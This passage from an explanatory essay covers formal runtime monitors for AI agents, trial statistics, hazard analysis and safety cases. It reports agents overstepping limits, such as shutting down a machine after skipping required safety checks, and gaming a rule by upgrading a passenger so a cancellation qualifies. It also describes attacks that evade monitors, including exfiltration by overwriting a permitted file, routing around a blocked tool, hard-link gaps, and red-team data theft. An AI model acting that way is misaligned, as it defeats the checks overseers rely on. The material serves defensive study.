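Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five small Qwen models on τ²-bench. Unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the monitor's message included only the fact that a call hadn't run, and to 70.9% when it also included the broken rule and a hint. These losses are much smaller than the earlier study would suggest, though the settings differ. Lean can also search for a permitted version of a blocked call. In replayed logs, it found one for 88 of the 252 calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of a wrong value. 64 of these corrections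 sent the refund to the original payment method.

### Guarding an agent that can run any command

A shop's agent has a limited set of tools with known effects, but an agent that writes software can run any command, and one command may start a program that reads files and contacts other computers. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) determines what a command does by running it in a disposable layer over the file system and recording its requests to the operating system. A proxy holds outgoing network requests until the monitor has checked them. Tether makes the command's changes permanent if the policy permits everything the command did, and otherwise discards them.

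Tether also labels data. Suppose an agent is allowed to upload a status report but not the company's inventory. It uploads the report, copies the inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because the copy gave the report file the label "sensitive". If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a transfer of data between them. This over-approximation is sound but causes some false alarms.

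The threat model assumes that the attacker controls every command and knows the policy, but can't alter the monitor or break out of the sandbox. For a policy of 24 rules, Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties in Lean, including that data labelled secret goes only to local computers. The proofs cover every starting state and sequences of any length. A language model helped write the proofs, which is acceptable because Lean checks every step.

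They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model judges proposed commands.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, out of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode with its own rules | 315 | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 | 55 (3.5%) |

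Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because it checks the command but not what the script will do. Fifty of Tether's 74 false alarms were edits to protected files that weren't part of the task, which a cautious operator might want to know about anyway. Another 17 came from commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files along with all the others.

Tether may not repeat its perfect score on unfamiliar attacks, because the 344 attacks include only those in which it could trace every step, and the team had refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks. Sistla and colleagues also judge that no formal monitor can handle 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other, because recognising the problem requires understanding the content. For example, an agent might add malicious code to a file it has permission to edit.

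### What the proofs take on trust

A verified monitor enforces the formula it receives, which may differ from what the organisation meant. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models preserved the meaning of only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions when translating them into a formal planning language. Soteria and LeanGuard therefore use rules that language models drafted and researchers corrected by hand. Drafting and correcting the rules took He and colleagues a few hours per benchmark, but they still found formulas to correct and rules to add while auditing their results.

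One of their test cases suggests how a formula can miss a policy's purpose. An unguarded agent upgraded a passenger to business class so that the reservation would qualify for cancellation. The airline's policy doesn't permit this workaround, but the benchmark gave the agent full credit. The published cancellation formula treats an earlier lookup showing business class as sufficient grounds, so an agent could satisfy it by upgrading the passenger, looking up the reservation again and then cancelling.

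The proofs also depend on accurate descriptions of the tools. If the shop's lookup tool returns yesterday's copy of an order, the monitor may permit a refund that staff already paid this morning. LeanGuard assumes that the software connecting it to the database correctly reports the current state. Descriptions can become outdated too. Microsoft found that a server supplying tools to its agent could expand what those tools did after setup, and nothing in the protocol would detect the change.

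Finally, every important action has to pass through the monitor. Sistla and colleagues had an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash try to steal files or change protected ones under Tether's supervision. The agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version of Tether and never against the third. One of the gaps they fixed involved hard links, which let one file have several names. The Lean proofs concern Tether's simplified list of actions, so they couldn't show that the tracer had left an action off the list. Microsoft had a similar problem when an agent could still perform a blocked action through a different tool. These faults were in the parts that connect the proof to the real system, as were the faults Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems.

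### Where a harm is visible

Better engineering can reduce those problems. It can't help if the harm never appears in anything the software records.

| Where the harm is visible | Example | What a monitor can do |
|---|---|---|
| In a single action | The agent uploads the customer database to a public website | Block the action |
| In the records of one task | The agent refunds the same kettle twice | Compare the action with earlier entries and block it |
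| In the records of many tasks | The agent refuses more claims from people who write poor English | Nothing during any one task, but the shop can compare the records later |
| In a person's beliefs, health or relations | A customer wrongly thinks she has no claim, a patient stops taking a medicine, or two colleagues fall out over an email | Nothing, unless the policy uses a substitute that the software can observe |

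Checking the record of an agent's actions can catch violations that checking each action alone would miss. Microsoft's agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because a similar case in its memory had been safe. The agent had authority to give the shutdown command, but a rule like P2, which requires five successful checks of the same machine first, would have blocked it if the monitor covered the path the agent used.

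Rules that cover only the kinds of calls and their order cannot express property P3, that the agent never leads a customer to give up a valid claim. The log contains a lookup and a message whether the agent explains how to claim for the cracked kettle or falsely says that opened goods are not refundable, so the rules must permit both messages or block both.

A policy that also examines the text still can't block only the messages that customers will react badly to. Suppose the agent sends two customers the same accurate message, asking for a photograph and promising a reply within ten working days. One customer sends the photograph. The other decides that the shop is stalling and throws the kettle away. The logs are identical when the agent sends the message, so any rule about the log must permit both messages or block both. Guarding against every possible reaction doesn't help either, since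 a worst-case analysis of P3 rules out almost every free message.

An accurate message can also mislead through what it omits. Even if "Most customers with a damaged kettle choose our 20% discount" is true, a customer may take it to mean that the shop doesn't give refunds.

Sankar and colleagues measured how much harm LeanGuard, a monitor of tool calls, fails to prevent. In customer service and travel, attacks that aimed to cause harm through the text of a reply succeeded in 41.0% of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it. Five kinds of direct attack on medical agents, including manipulated diagnoses and ignored allergies, succeeded in 21.4% to 37.0% of runs with LeanGuard. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a language model that classifies content, but any guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

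### Redesigning the task

An organisation can also change the task so that more of the harm becomes visible to software. The shop could take away the agent's ability to write freely and give it a dozen approved messages. It could then add a rule for the message that refuses a claim:

$$\forall c \in \text{Refuse}\;\;\exists c' \in \text{Lookup}:\quad c' \prec c \;\wedge\; \text{order}(c') = \text{order}(c) \;\wedge\; \text{age}(c') > 30 \text{ days}.$$

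Here $\text{age}(c')$ is the age of the order that the lookup returned. The induction used for P2 now proves that the agent never refuses a claim within the shop's 30-day limit. The agent also can't say that opened goods are not refundable, because no approved message contains that statement.

Accurate messages may still discourage people, so the shop could reduce what customers lose by giving up. Customers could register a claim on a form before they reach the agent, and the agent would have no tool for closing it. If staff hadn't refused the claim within 14 days, ordinary software would pay the $40, even if the customer had lost patience on the second day. She could lose a valid claim through discouragement only by pressing a "withdraw" button, and the shop could wait a week before acting on it in case she changed her mind. This comes close to P3 without a model of what customers believe,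 though it doesn't protect someone who withdraws because of a misunderstanding that lasts longer than a week.

Reversible transactions help in a similar way. Tether can discard the result of a command, so it can let an agent try one, and a shop can correct a payment to the wrong card. But the shop can't take back a message that a customer has read, and she may have thrown the kettle away by the time a correction arrives.

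These changes make the agent less useful. A customer whose kettle cracked and scalded her hand needs an answer that nobody wrote in advance, so the agent has to pass her to a person. If the shop pays claims automatically after 14 days, staff must examine every claim before then, or the shop will pay false ones too.

Sankar and colleagues used a second benchmark, which tests resistance to attacks, to measure how much a strict design reduces success on ordinary tasks. They let agents read records but not change anything. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.9% of cases instead of 57.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom support, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

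Requiring a person to confirm an action restricts the agent less than banning the action. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one exact action and lets the agent use it only once. Its theorem covers whether a valid, unused confirmation exists, but not whether the customer understood what she was confirming.

Frequent confirmations also take up people's time. Microsoft's agent can read without approval, needs a person's approval to change anything, and can't delete at all. Microsoft says that if every meaningful action needs approval, a human is still operating the system one click at a time. It is therefore building a separate guard that scores each action's risk based on the operation, its target and the evidence for the action. Low-risk changes could then proceed without approval, but they would be allowed by a judgement of risk instead of a fixed rule that someone could verify.

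## Evidence from real use in place of a model

Medicine has no plant model of a person, apart from special cases such as the virtual diabetes patients, and regulators approve drugs without one. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors used it because they could see what it did for patients, although nobody knew how it worked until the 1970s. Regulators require trials that start small, statistics on what went wrong, and monitoring after approval. In some other risky industries, operators must also write a safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough. Some people think AI should go through the same steps, and Utah already tests AI prescribing in stages.

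The main advantage of trials is that the customers are real, so nobody has to list what they might do or train a model to imitate them. But like simulated conversations, trials can't establish P3, that the refund agent never leads a customer to give up a valid claim.

### What a clean record proves

The calculation for 1,000 simulated conversations works for any number of real uses, $n$, if each use fails independently with the same probability $p$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which the chance of no failures falls to 5%:

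$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 uses without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3%. After 1,000 it could be as high as 0.3%, as in the simulation, but with real customers there is no simulator error to add. One failure in $n$ uses raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a common stomach virus, after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. Within a year, doctors' reports showed that it sometimes caused a dangerous bowel obstruction, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The risk was roughly 1 in 10,000, too low to stand out in trials of that size. The makers of the next two vaccines against the virus each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. Nobody needed a model of how the vaccine caused the obstruction, but some infants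 were harmed before monitoring detected the problem.

For P3, the shop also has to know whether the agent caused customers to give up, since some would have done so with human staff. It can find out by assigning customers at random to the agent or to staff, without needing a theory of why they give up. Suppose each handles 1,000 customers with valid claims, and 90 give up with the agent and 60 with staff. The agent then causes a net loss of about 30 claims per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 53. The shop can also phone some of the customers who went silent and ask what they had understood, which isn't possible with simulated customers.

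The result is still an average. If the agent discouraged 30 customers who would have persisted with staff, and encouraged 30 others who would have given up, the trial would show no difference, even though the agent had violated P3 with 30 customers.

### AI prescribing in Utah

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne. The table applies the $3/n$ rule to the stages described in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The bounds illustrate the rule and are not results of the pilot. They assume that no errors occurred and that the physicians would have caught any that did.

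| Stage | Physician review | Illustrative 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 3% |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards | 0.6% |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case involving an escalation or a side effect | Depends on the sample |

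To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Five disagreements among the first 100 patients would meet the first target, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 10%. A disagreement isn't necessarily harmful, since two physicians may prefer different creams. Five hundred patients without a serious adverse event would put an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of such events, which would still allow 60 among 10,000 later patients. Decades of experience with acne creams, rather than the pilot, make that many very unlikely.

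Sampling in the third stage can miss errors that nobody reports. If 5 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time.

Utah's earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, shows that it also matters which cases are counted. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) describes the pilot's AI system, which renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system could at first advance after 250 prescriptions in total, or little more than one per drug if spread evenly. The state later changed the rule to require 250 in each group of medications. With no failures, that would give a bound of 1.2% on the failure rate for each group, but it wouldn't show that every drug in a group is equally safe.

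Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the broadcaster KUER published. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests. The company behind the AI reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. However, in 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they make up more than 2% of that group.

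Short trials can also miss slow harms. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep renewing a medicine without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The first two stages of the Nolla pilot may last only four and eight weeks. That may be long enough for acne creams, but a similar trial of blood pressure drugs could end before a harmful renewal had any visible effect.

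### Failures too rare to count

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

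Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has since driven enough miles to measure less severe crashes. In its own comparison, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 80% fewer crashes with any injury. This is strong evidence that the cars prevent injuries, and Waymo obtained it without a complete model of how other drivers behave. The distance is too short to draw the same conclusion about deaths. At the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, we would expect about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 25% chance of causing none.

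A larger fleet collects miles faster, but then most of the evidence comes from cars that already carry the public. The software also changes along the way. Anyone who adds up miles from different versions assumes that the newest is at least as safe as the earlier ones, and can't confirm this from the total alone.

A popular language agent can have a million conversations in a day, so it could establish a bound of 3 in a million on its failure rate much sooner than a car could. But somebody has to recognise each failure, and a misled customer may never find out. For a disaster that must not happen even once, there may be no acceptable number of trials. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing this directly would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one aircraft. Engineers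 instead combine test results for parts with a model of how those parts could fail together, so safety engineering still needs models, even though it can do without a complete model of people.

### Limits based on past errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed with colleagues, gives a limit for each new case, whereas a failure count gives one figure for a whole population.

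Suppose a program predicts how many days a customer will take to send a photograph. The shop tests it on 99 past customers whose data it didn't use to build the program, and records how many days later than predicted each one replied. The 90th smallest of these delays is 4 days, so the shop sets a limit for each new customer by adding 4 days to the prediction. If the program predicts 3 days for the next customer, the limit is 7 days.

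This limit holds with a probability of at least 90% if the new customer is no different from the others. Including the new customer's, there are 100 delays, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest. The program doesn't have to be accurate, since a poor one only makes the limits longer.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 customers is equally likely. Its guarantee is also only an average across customers. If 90% of customers are fluent in English and the limit holds for 95% of them, the limit could hold for only 45% of the others and still hold for 90% overall.

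When the population shifts, the 90% no longer applies. If $\delta$ measures the difference between past and new customers in the same way as it did between simulated and real ones, the limit holds with a probability of at least

$$0.9 - \delta.$$

Suppose that after Christmas, 30% of customers received their kettle as a gift and always exceed the limit because they first have to ask for the receipt. The limit then holds for 90% of the remaining 70%, or 63% of all customers. Here $\delta$ is 0.3, so the formula guarantees at least 60%.

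If the shop knows how the mix of customers has changed, it can give more weight to past customers who resemble the new ones. This works only if similar customers still behave as they did before. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method that doesn't need this assumption. It makes the limits longer after each miss and slightly shorter after each success. With a typical setting, the share of misses over 10,000 customers stays within one percentage point of 10%, whatever the customers do, although the method may sometimes have to give no limit at all. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so many misses could still occur in the week after Christmas. The agent's own behaviour may also cause a shift.

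### Hazard analysis of a whole organisation

Statistics can show how often a known failure occurs, but not which failures to count. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to identify those failures. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed, as both TCAS units did at Überlingen.

For the refund office, an analyst would work through four steps:

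1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is that customers don't get money the shop owes them, and the hazard is that a valid claim expires unpaid.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. Managers set targets for the agent, the agent tells customers what to do, and managers see refund totals and complaints.
3. For each instruction, ask whether harm could follow from not giving it, from giving it, from giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or from stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. For example, the agent might ask for a photograph on the day before a claim expires.
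4. Work out how each unsafe instruction could come about. Customers who give up rarely complain, so managers may see only that refunds cost less, and choose the version of the agent that discourages the most people.

The last scenario involves no software fault, and a test of the agent alone wouldn't reveal it. The analysis also suggests phoning some of the customers who went silent as a remedy. It doesn't give probabilities, and the analysts may overlook a hazard.

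Doctronic's system for renewing prescriptions raises the same questions. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine who found nothing in public documents to show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results. Some of the drugs on its list require blood tests for safe use. The system has rules for passing difficult cases to a physician, but the researchers point out that such rules can't respond to information the system never receives.

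*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical language agent working inside an AI company. It lists unsafe control actions, traces how some of them could lead to a loss, and concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning the safety requirements from STPA into enforceable rules about data and the order of tool calls. A monitor like Soteria could then enforce these rules, and the hazard analysis would help explain why the organisation chose them.

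### What a safety case states

A safety case states that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. It divides this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil installations after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

The shop's main claim might be that its agent is safe enough to handle refunds of up to $100. The shop could support this with proofs of P1 and P2, a trial showing that no more customers give up with the agent than with staff, and evidence that weekly phone calls would soon reveal a change. The safety case would also state its assumptions, for example that the trial included the kinds of customers the agent will deal with at Christmas.

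Mylius took the scenario for the STPA study from *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025), which argues that an AI company's internal agent won't leak sensitive information, even if it tries. The evidence comes from a test in a copy of the company's systems, where a red team, a group that plays the attacker, builds models that try to steal data. The argument depends on three claims: that the red team's models are at least as good at stealing data as the real agent, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that the company extrapolates cautiously from the results. The second claim is the same kind of assumption as exchangeability, but nobody can check it by sorting past errors.

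Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) makes a similar argument about models in use. It concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". This conclusion is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence rather than a calculation from a formula. Outside readers can still challenge each step of the argument, which is harder to do with a bare statement that a model passed its tests.

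A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had missed serious dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this discouraged them from looking for a rare failure.

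### The risk to people in the trial

A trial can measure a risk only by exposing people to it, unless reviewers catch every error in time. The Utah Medical Licensing Board made this objection to the Doctronic pilot. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme. They had learned about it only after it went live. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review becomes occasional as such pilots advance. Patients in the later stages therefore have less protection, and the evidence that occasional review is safe comes from stages in which physicians still checked every prescription.

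The state declined to suspend the pilot. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that later phases would depend on demonstrated safety, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. This is a good answer for the first phase, when the AI's mistakes harm patients only if the physician also misses them. It is less convincing for later phases, when a physician may discover a mistake only after the patient has taken the medicine.

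The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also limits what can go wrong. It is less willing to test uses where errors would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has excluded controlled substances and emergency care from its prescribing pilots. By this standard, acne cream is a sensible first trial for new prescriptions, because a patient can usually stop using it if it irritates the skin.

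The refund agent suits this approach even better. If the shop lets it handle 100 claims of at most $40 each, customers can lose no more than $4,000 in refunds. Staff can review all 100 conversations within a week and pay anyone the agent wrongly turned away. Customers then face little more than a delay, provided that staff also contact those who gave up without complaining.

This reply holds only if limiting the number of people in a trial also limits the harm. An agent could control a regional power grid for just one hour, with a single operator, and a bad command could still cut off power to a million people. Staff could restore the power later, but they could not undo the harm to a patient whose ventilator had stopped.

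## How accurately people can be predicted, and how accurate a proof needs the prediction to be

When a trial would be too dangerous, as with an AI system that controls a power grid, engineers have to rely more on a model. If the outcome depends on people, the model has to predict what they will do. The required accuracy depends on how many predictions the proof relies on.

### Small errors over many steps

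Suppose a system provably stays safe for $n$ steps in a model, and the model may be wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the real system then stays safe for all $n$ steps with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

The model is wrong at a step if something happens that it ruled out. For the refund agent, a step could be one message and the customer's reaction to it. With an error of 1% per step, the guarantee for a 20-step conversation is $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, so up to about 1,800 of 10,000 conversations could go wrong. An agent that runs an office for weeks might take 1,000 steps, and even with an error of 0.1% per step, its guarantee would be 37%.

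Working backwards gives the accuracy that a 95% guarantee requires.

| Steps | Largest allowed error per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.26% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% |

The real system may do better than this, because a customer can react in an unforeseen way and still get the refund. The model's errors may also be concentrated in a few customers. If 1% of customers never behave as the model predicts and the other 99% always do, the model is right throughout 99% of conversations, not 82%. But the shop would need evidence of this clustering before claiming the higher figure.

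A worst-case envelope, such as a limit on how hard the car in front may brake, avoids this calculation only if nobody ever leaves it. In that case $\epsilon$ is zero and the guarantee is 100% for any number of steps. If people leave the envelope with a probability of 0.1% at each step, the chance that they stay inside for 1,000 steps is again 37%. A wider envelope makes exits rarer, but less can be proved from it. A runtime monitor helps only if it detects each exit in time.

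### Predicting what happens in people's lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, using data collected from the child's birth to age nine. The score was 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. The best entries did only modestly better than a regression with four variables.

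Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tried 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were still hard to predict. Some were much easier, but even for these the models typically did little better than a very simple benchmark. The sample of 2,121 families was small for a dataset with more than 15,000 variables, so more data might have helped.

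Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) had far more data in *Births are difficult to predict*. They asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams used a survey of about 1,400 people, and others used government registers covering about 6 million.

| Data | Share of actual births the best model predicted | Share of its predicted births that happened |
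|---|---|---|
| Registers | 64% | 55% |
| Survey | 66% | 91% |

The results aren't fully comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But the registers lacked people's own plans, and their other data evidently didn't make up for that. A single survey variable, whether and when people intended to have a child, predicted births almost as well as the best survey model. When Sivak and colleagues removed it from two models, performance dropped substantially. Adding more people's records didn't make up for the missing plans either, since the best register model improved little after the first 100,000 people. The shop may learn more by asking customers whether they still want to pursue a claim than from years of purchase records.

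Chance also limits these predictions, since two couples with identical plans may conceive at different times. Sivak and colleagues simulated this and other sources of biological chance to estimate the best achievable score. On a measure that combines the two columns of the table, they estimated it at between 0.86 and 0.94 out of 1, while the best survey model scored 0.76. Biological chance therefore explains only part of the shortfall from a perfect score, and the rest could come from poor data, poor methods or other kinds of chance.

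### Predicting what a person will answer

A verifier of the refund agent usually needs to predict what a customer will do next, rather than where she will be in three years. Tests of digital twins are closer to this short-term prediction. A digital twin is a language model given information about a real person and asked to answer as that person would.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. On 177 questions from a national survey, the twins gave the same answer as the person 69% of the time. When the people answered again two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 81% of the time. Relative to that consistency, Park and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for twins that knew only a few demographic facts. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*,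 give the revised figures as 0.83 and 0.74.

Dividing a digital twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency is a fair way to judge the twin, but a proof can't use the resulting higher figure. If a customer's reaction varies from week to week, the proof has to cover every reaction she might have.

Twins do much worse in unfamiliar situations. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy, measured by how close the twin's answer was to the person's on each scale, was 0.748 for these twins, 0.746 for twins given only demographic information, and 0.629 for random answers. The detailed twins were slightly better at ranking people, but their average correlation with the real answers was still only 0.20.

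Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results from an ordinary German household survey, where their best twins reached an accuracy of 0.788 and a correlation of 0.59. One likely reason is that their test questions came from the same survey as the information about each person, whereas Peng and colleagues took theirs from new studies. The refund agent's customers are closer to the case Peng and colleagues tested, because the agent keeps writing new messages.

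The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies also varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This may not hurt average accuracy, because a guess near the middle is rarely far off, but the people far from the middle matter most for a safety proof. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes from personality tests that a low average error doesn't show that a twin reflects the individual.

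### Predicting choices in experiments

Centaur is a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments (Helmholtz Munich, *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*). The preprint *Centaur* (2024) reports that the model predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. Its accuracy was up to 64%, according to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*.

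*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) showed why predicting one choice at a time isn't enough. In one task, a player chooses between two options. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. If a player notices and switches once in 100 rounds, a rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right for 98 of the last 99 choices, but misses the switch. The same rule would never switch if it played the game itself.

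Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted the next choice well when it was given the earlier choices, which in this test came from a standard learning model instead of people. When it had to continue from its own choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In a second task, with human data, it again predicted well but played quite differently from people. The Centaur preprint had reported a good match on that kind of task, so researchers still disagree about how well it simulates people. A proof about a 20-step conversation needs a model that can continue from its own predictions, because the customer's real replies aren't available in advance.

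Another criticism is that Centaur makes too little use of a task's instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order always to choose "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than specialised models did, apparently from patterns in the earlier choices. It did less well than with the original instructions, so it was making some use of them. A change in the shop agent's wording is like a change in the instructions, so a model that relies mainly on what customers did before may miss the effect of a new message.

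There is also evidence in Centaur's favour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used results from 208,021 participants and found that Centaur predicted people better than its starting model did, even on tasks outside its training. The paper also found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting people than it was before, and that this gap has grown in newer models. Personal details such as age and education barely improved predictions for individuals.

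### Predicting average effects

Language models are much better at predicting how a change affects people on average. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. The predicted and actual effects were strongly correlated, even for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version of this work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. GPT-4 is now an old model, so more accurate predictions are probably possible.

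However, the predicted effects were consistently too large. Park and colleagues found the same with their twins. Across five experiments, the correlation between the twins' effects and the human ones was 0.98, but one effect that was 0.33 standard deviations in humans was 2.97 in the twins. The high correlation depends heavily on one very large effect, and across the other four it is about 0.75.

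An exaggerated prediction can be harmless or dangerous. If a model overestimates how many customers a colder tone will drive away, the shop will be too cautious. If it predicts that a reminder will save eight claims in a hundred and the reminder saves only three, a guarantee that relied on the prediction is false.

Predictions can also be accurate on average but wrong about individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared people with their digital twins on 12 well-known effects. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the effect was 0.76 for people and 0.94 for twins, but the correlation between individuals and their twins was only 0.003 after adjusting for which version they saw. In an experiment on sunk costs, the effect was −0.62 for people and 0.91 for twins, so even the direction was wrong. These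 twins used GPT-4.1-mini. In a separate test that included newer models such as GPT-5.4, some measures improved, but not reliably enough for twins to replace human participants.

### Which predictions a guarantee needs

| Prediction | Current evidence | Guarantee it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | Often right about which effects are larger, but the sizes are too large | "At most 12% of valid claims are lost" |
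| Individuals | Modest, especially in new situations | "This customer will reply within seven days" |
| Rare reactions | Little direct evidence, and twins vary too little | "No customer gives up because of a message" |

The first kind of guarantee doesn't require knowing which customers will give up. The shop could use a model to choose promising messages, measure the actual dropout rate for each, and add a margin. Individual predictions would still let it give extra help to the right people.

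P3, that the agent never leads a customer to give up a valid claim, needs the third kind. Average accuracy is of very little use here. About 6% of the families in the Fragile Families training data had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, so a model that never predicted an eviction would be right 94% of the time. In the Dutch challenge, all five of the best register models missed the same 21% of people who had a child, so adding a second or third of these models as a safeguard would not have caught those cases.

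Even a very good warning system would leave some customers unprotected. Suppose 50 of 10,000 customers would give up after a particular message, and a model identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of the others. The shop could pay all 543 flagged customers without asking them for anything more. This would protect 45 of the 50 at a modest cost, but the other five would still lose their money.

A nondeterministic model could cover those five without predicting who they are. But someone still has to show that its set of reactions includes every real one, and none of these studies tested that.

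### Would a dangerous AI show that good models are possible?

Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can make complicated plans and carry them out reliably. If such an AI is possible, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. The argument depends on four premises:

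1. A dangerous AI could reliably carry out complicated plans among people.
2. It could do this only by predicting accurately how people would respond.
3. Predictions good enough for its plans would also be good enough for a safety proof.
4. People could get a model with this accuracy in a form they can check, and early enough to use it.

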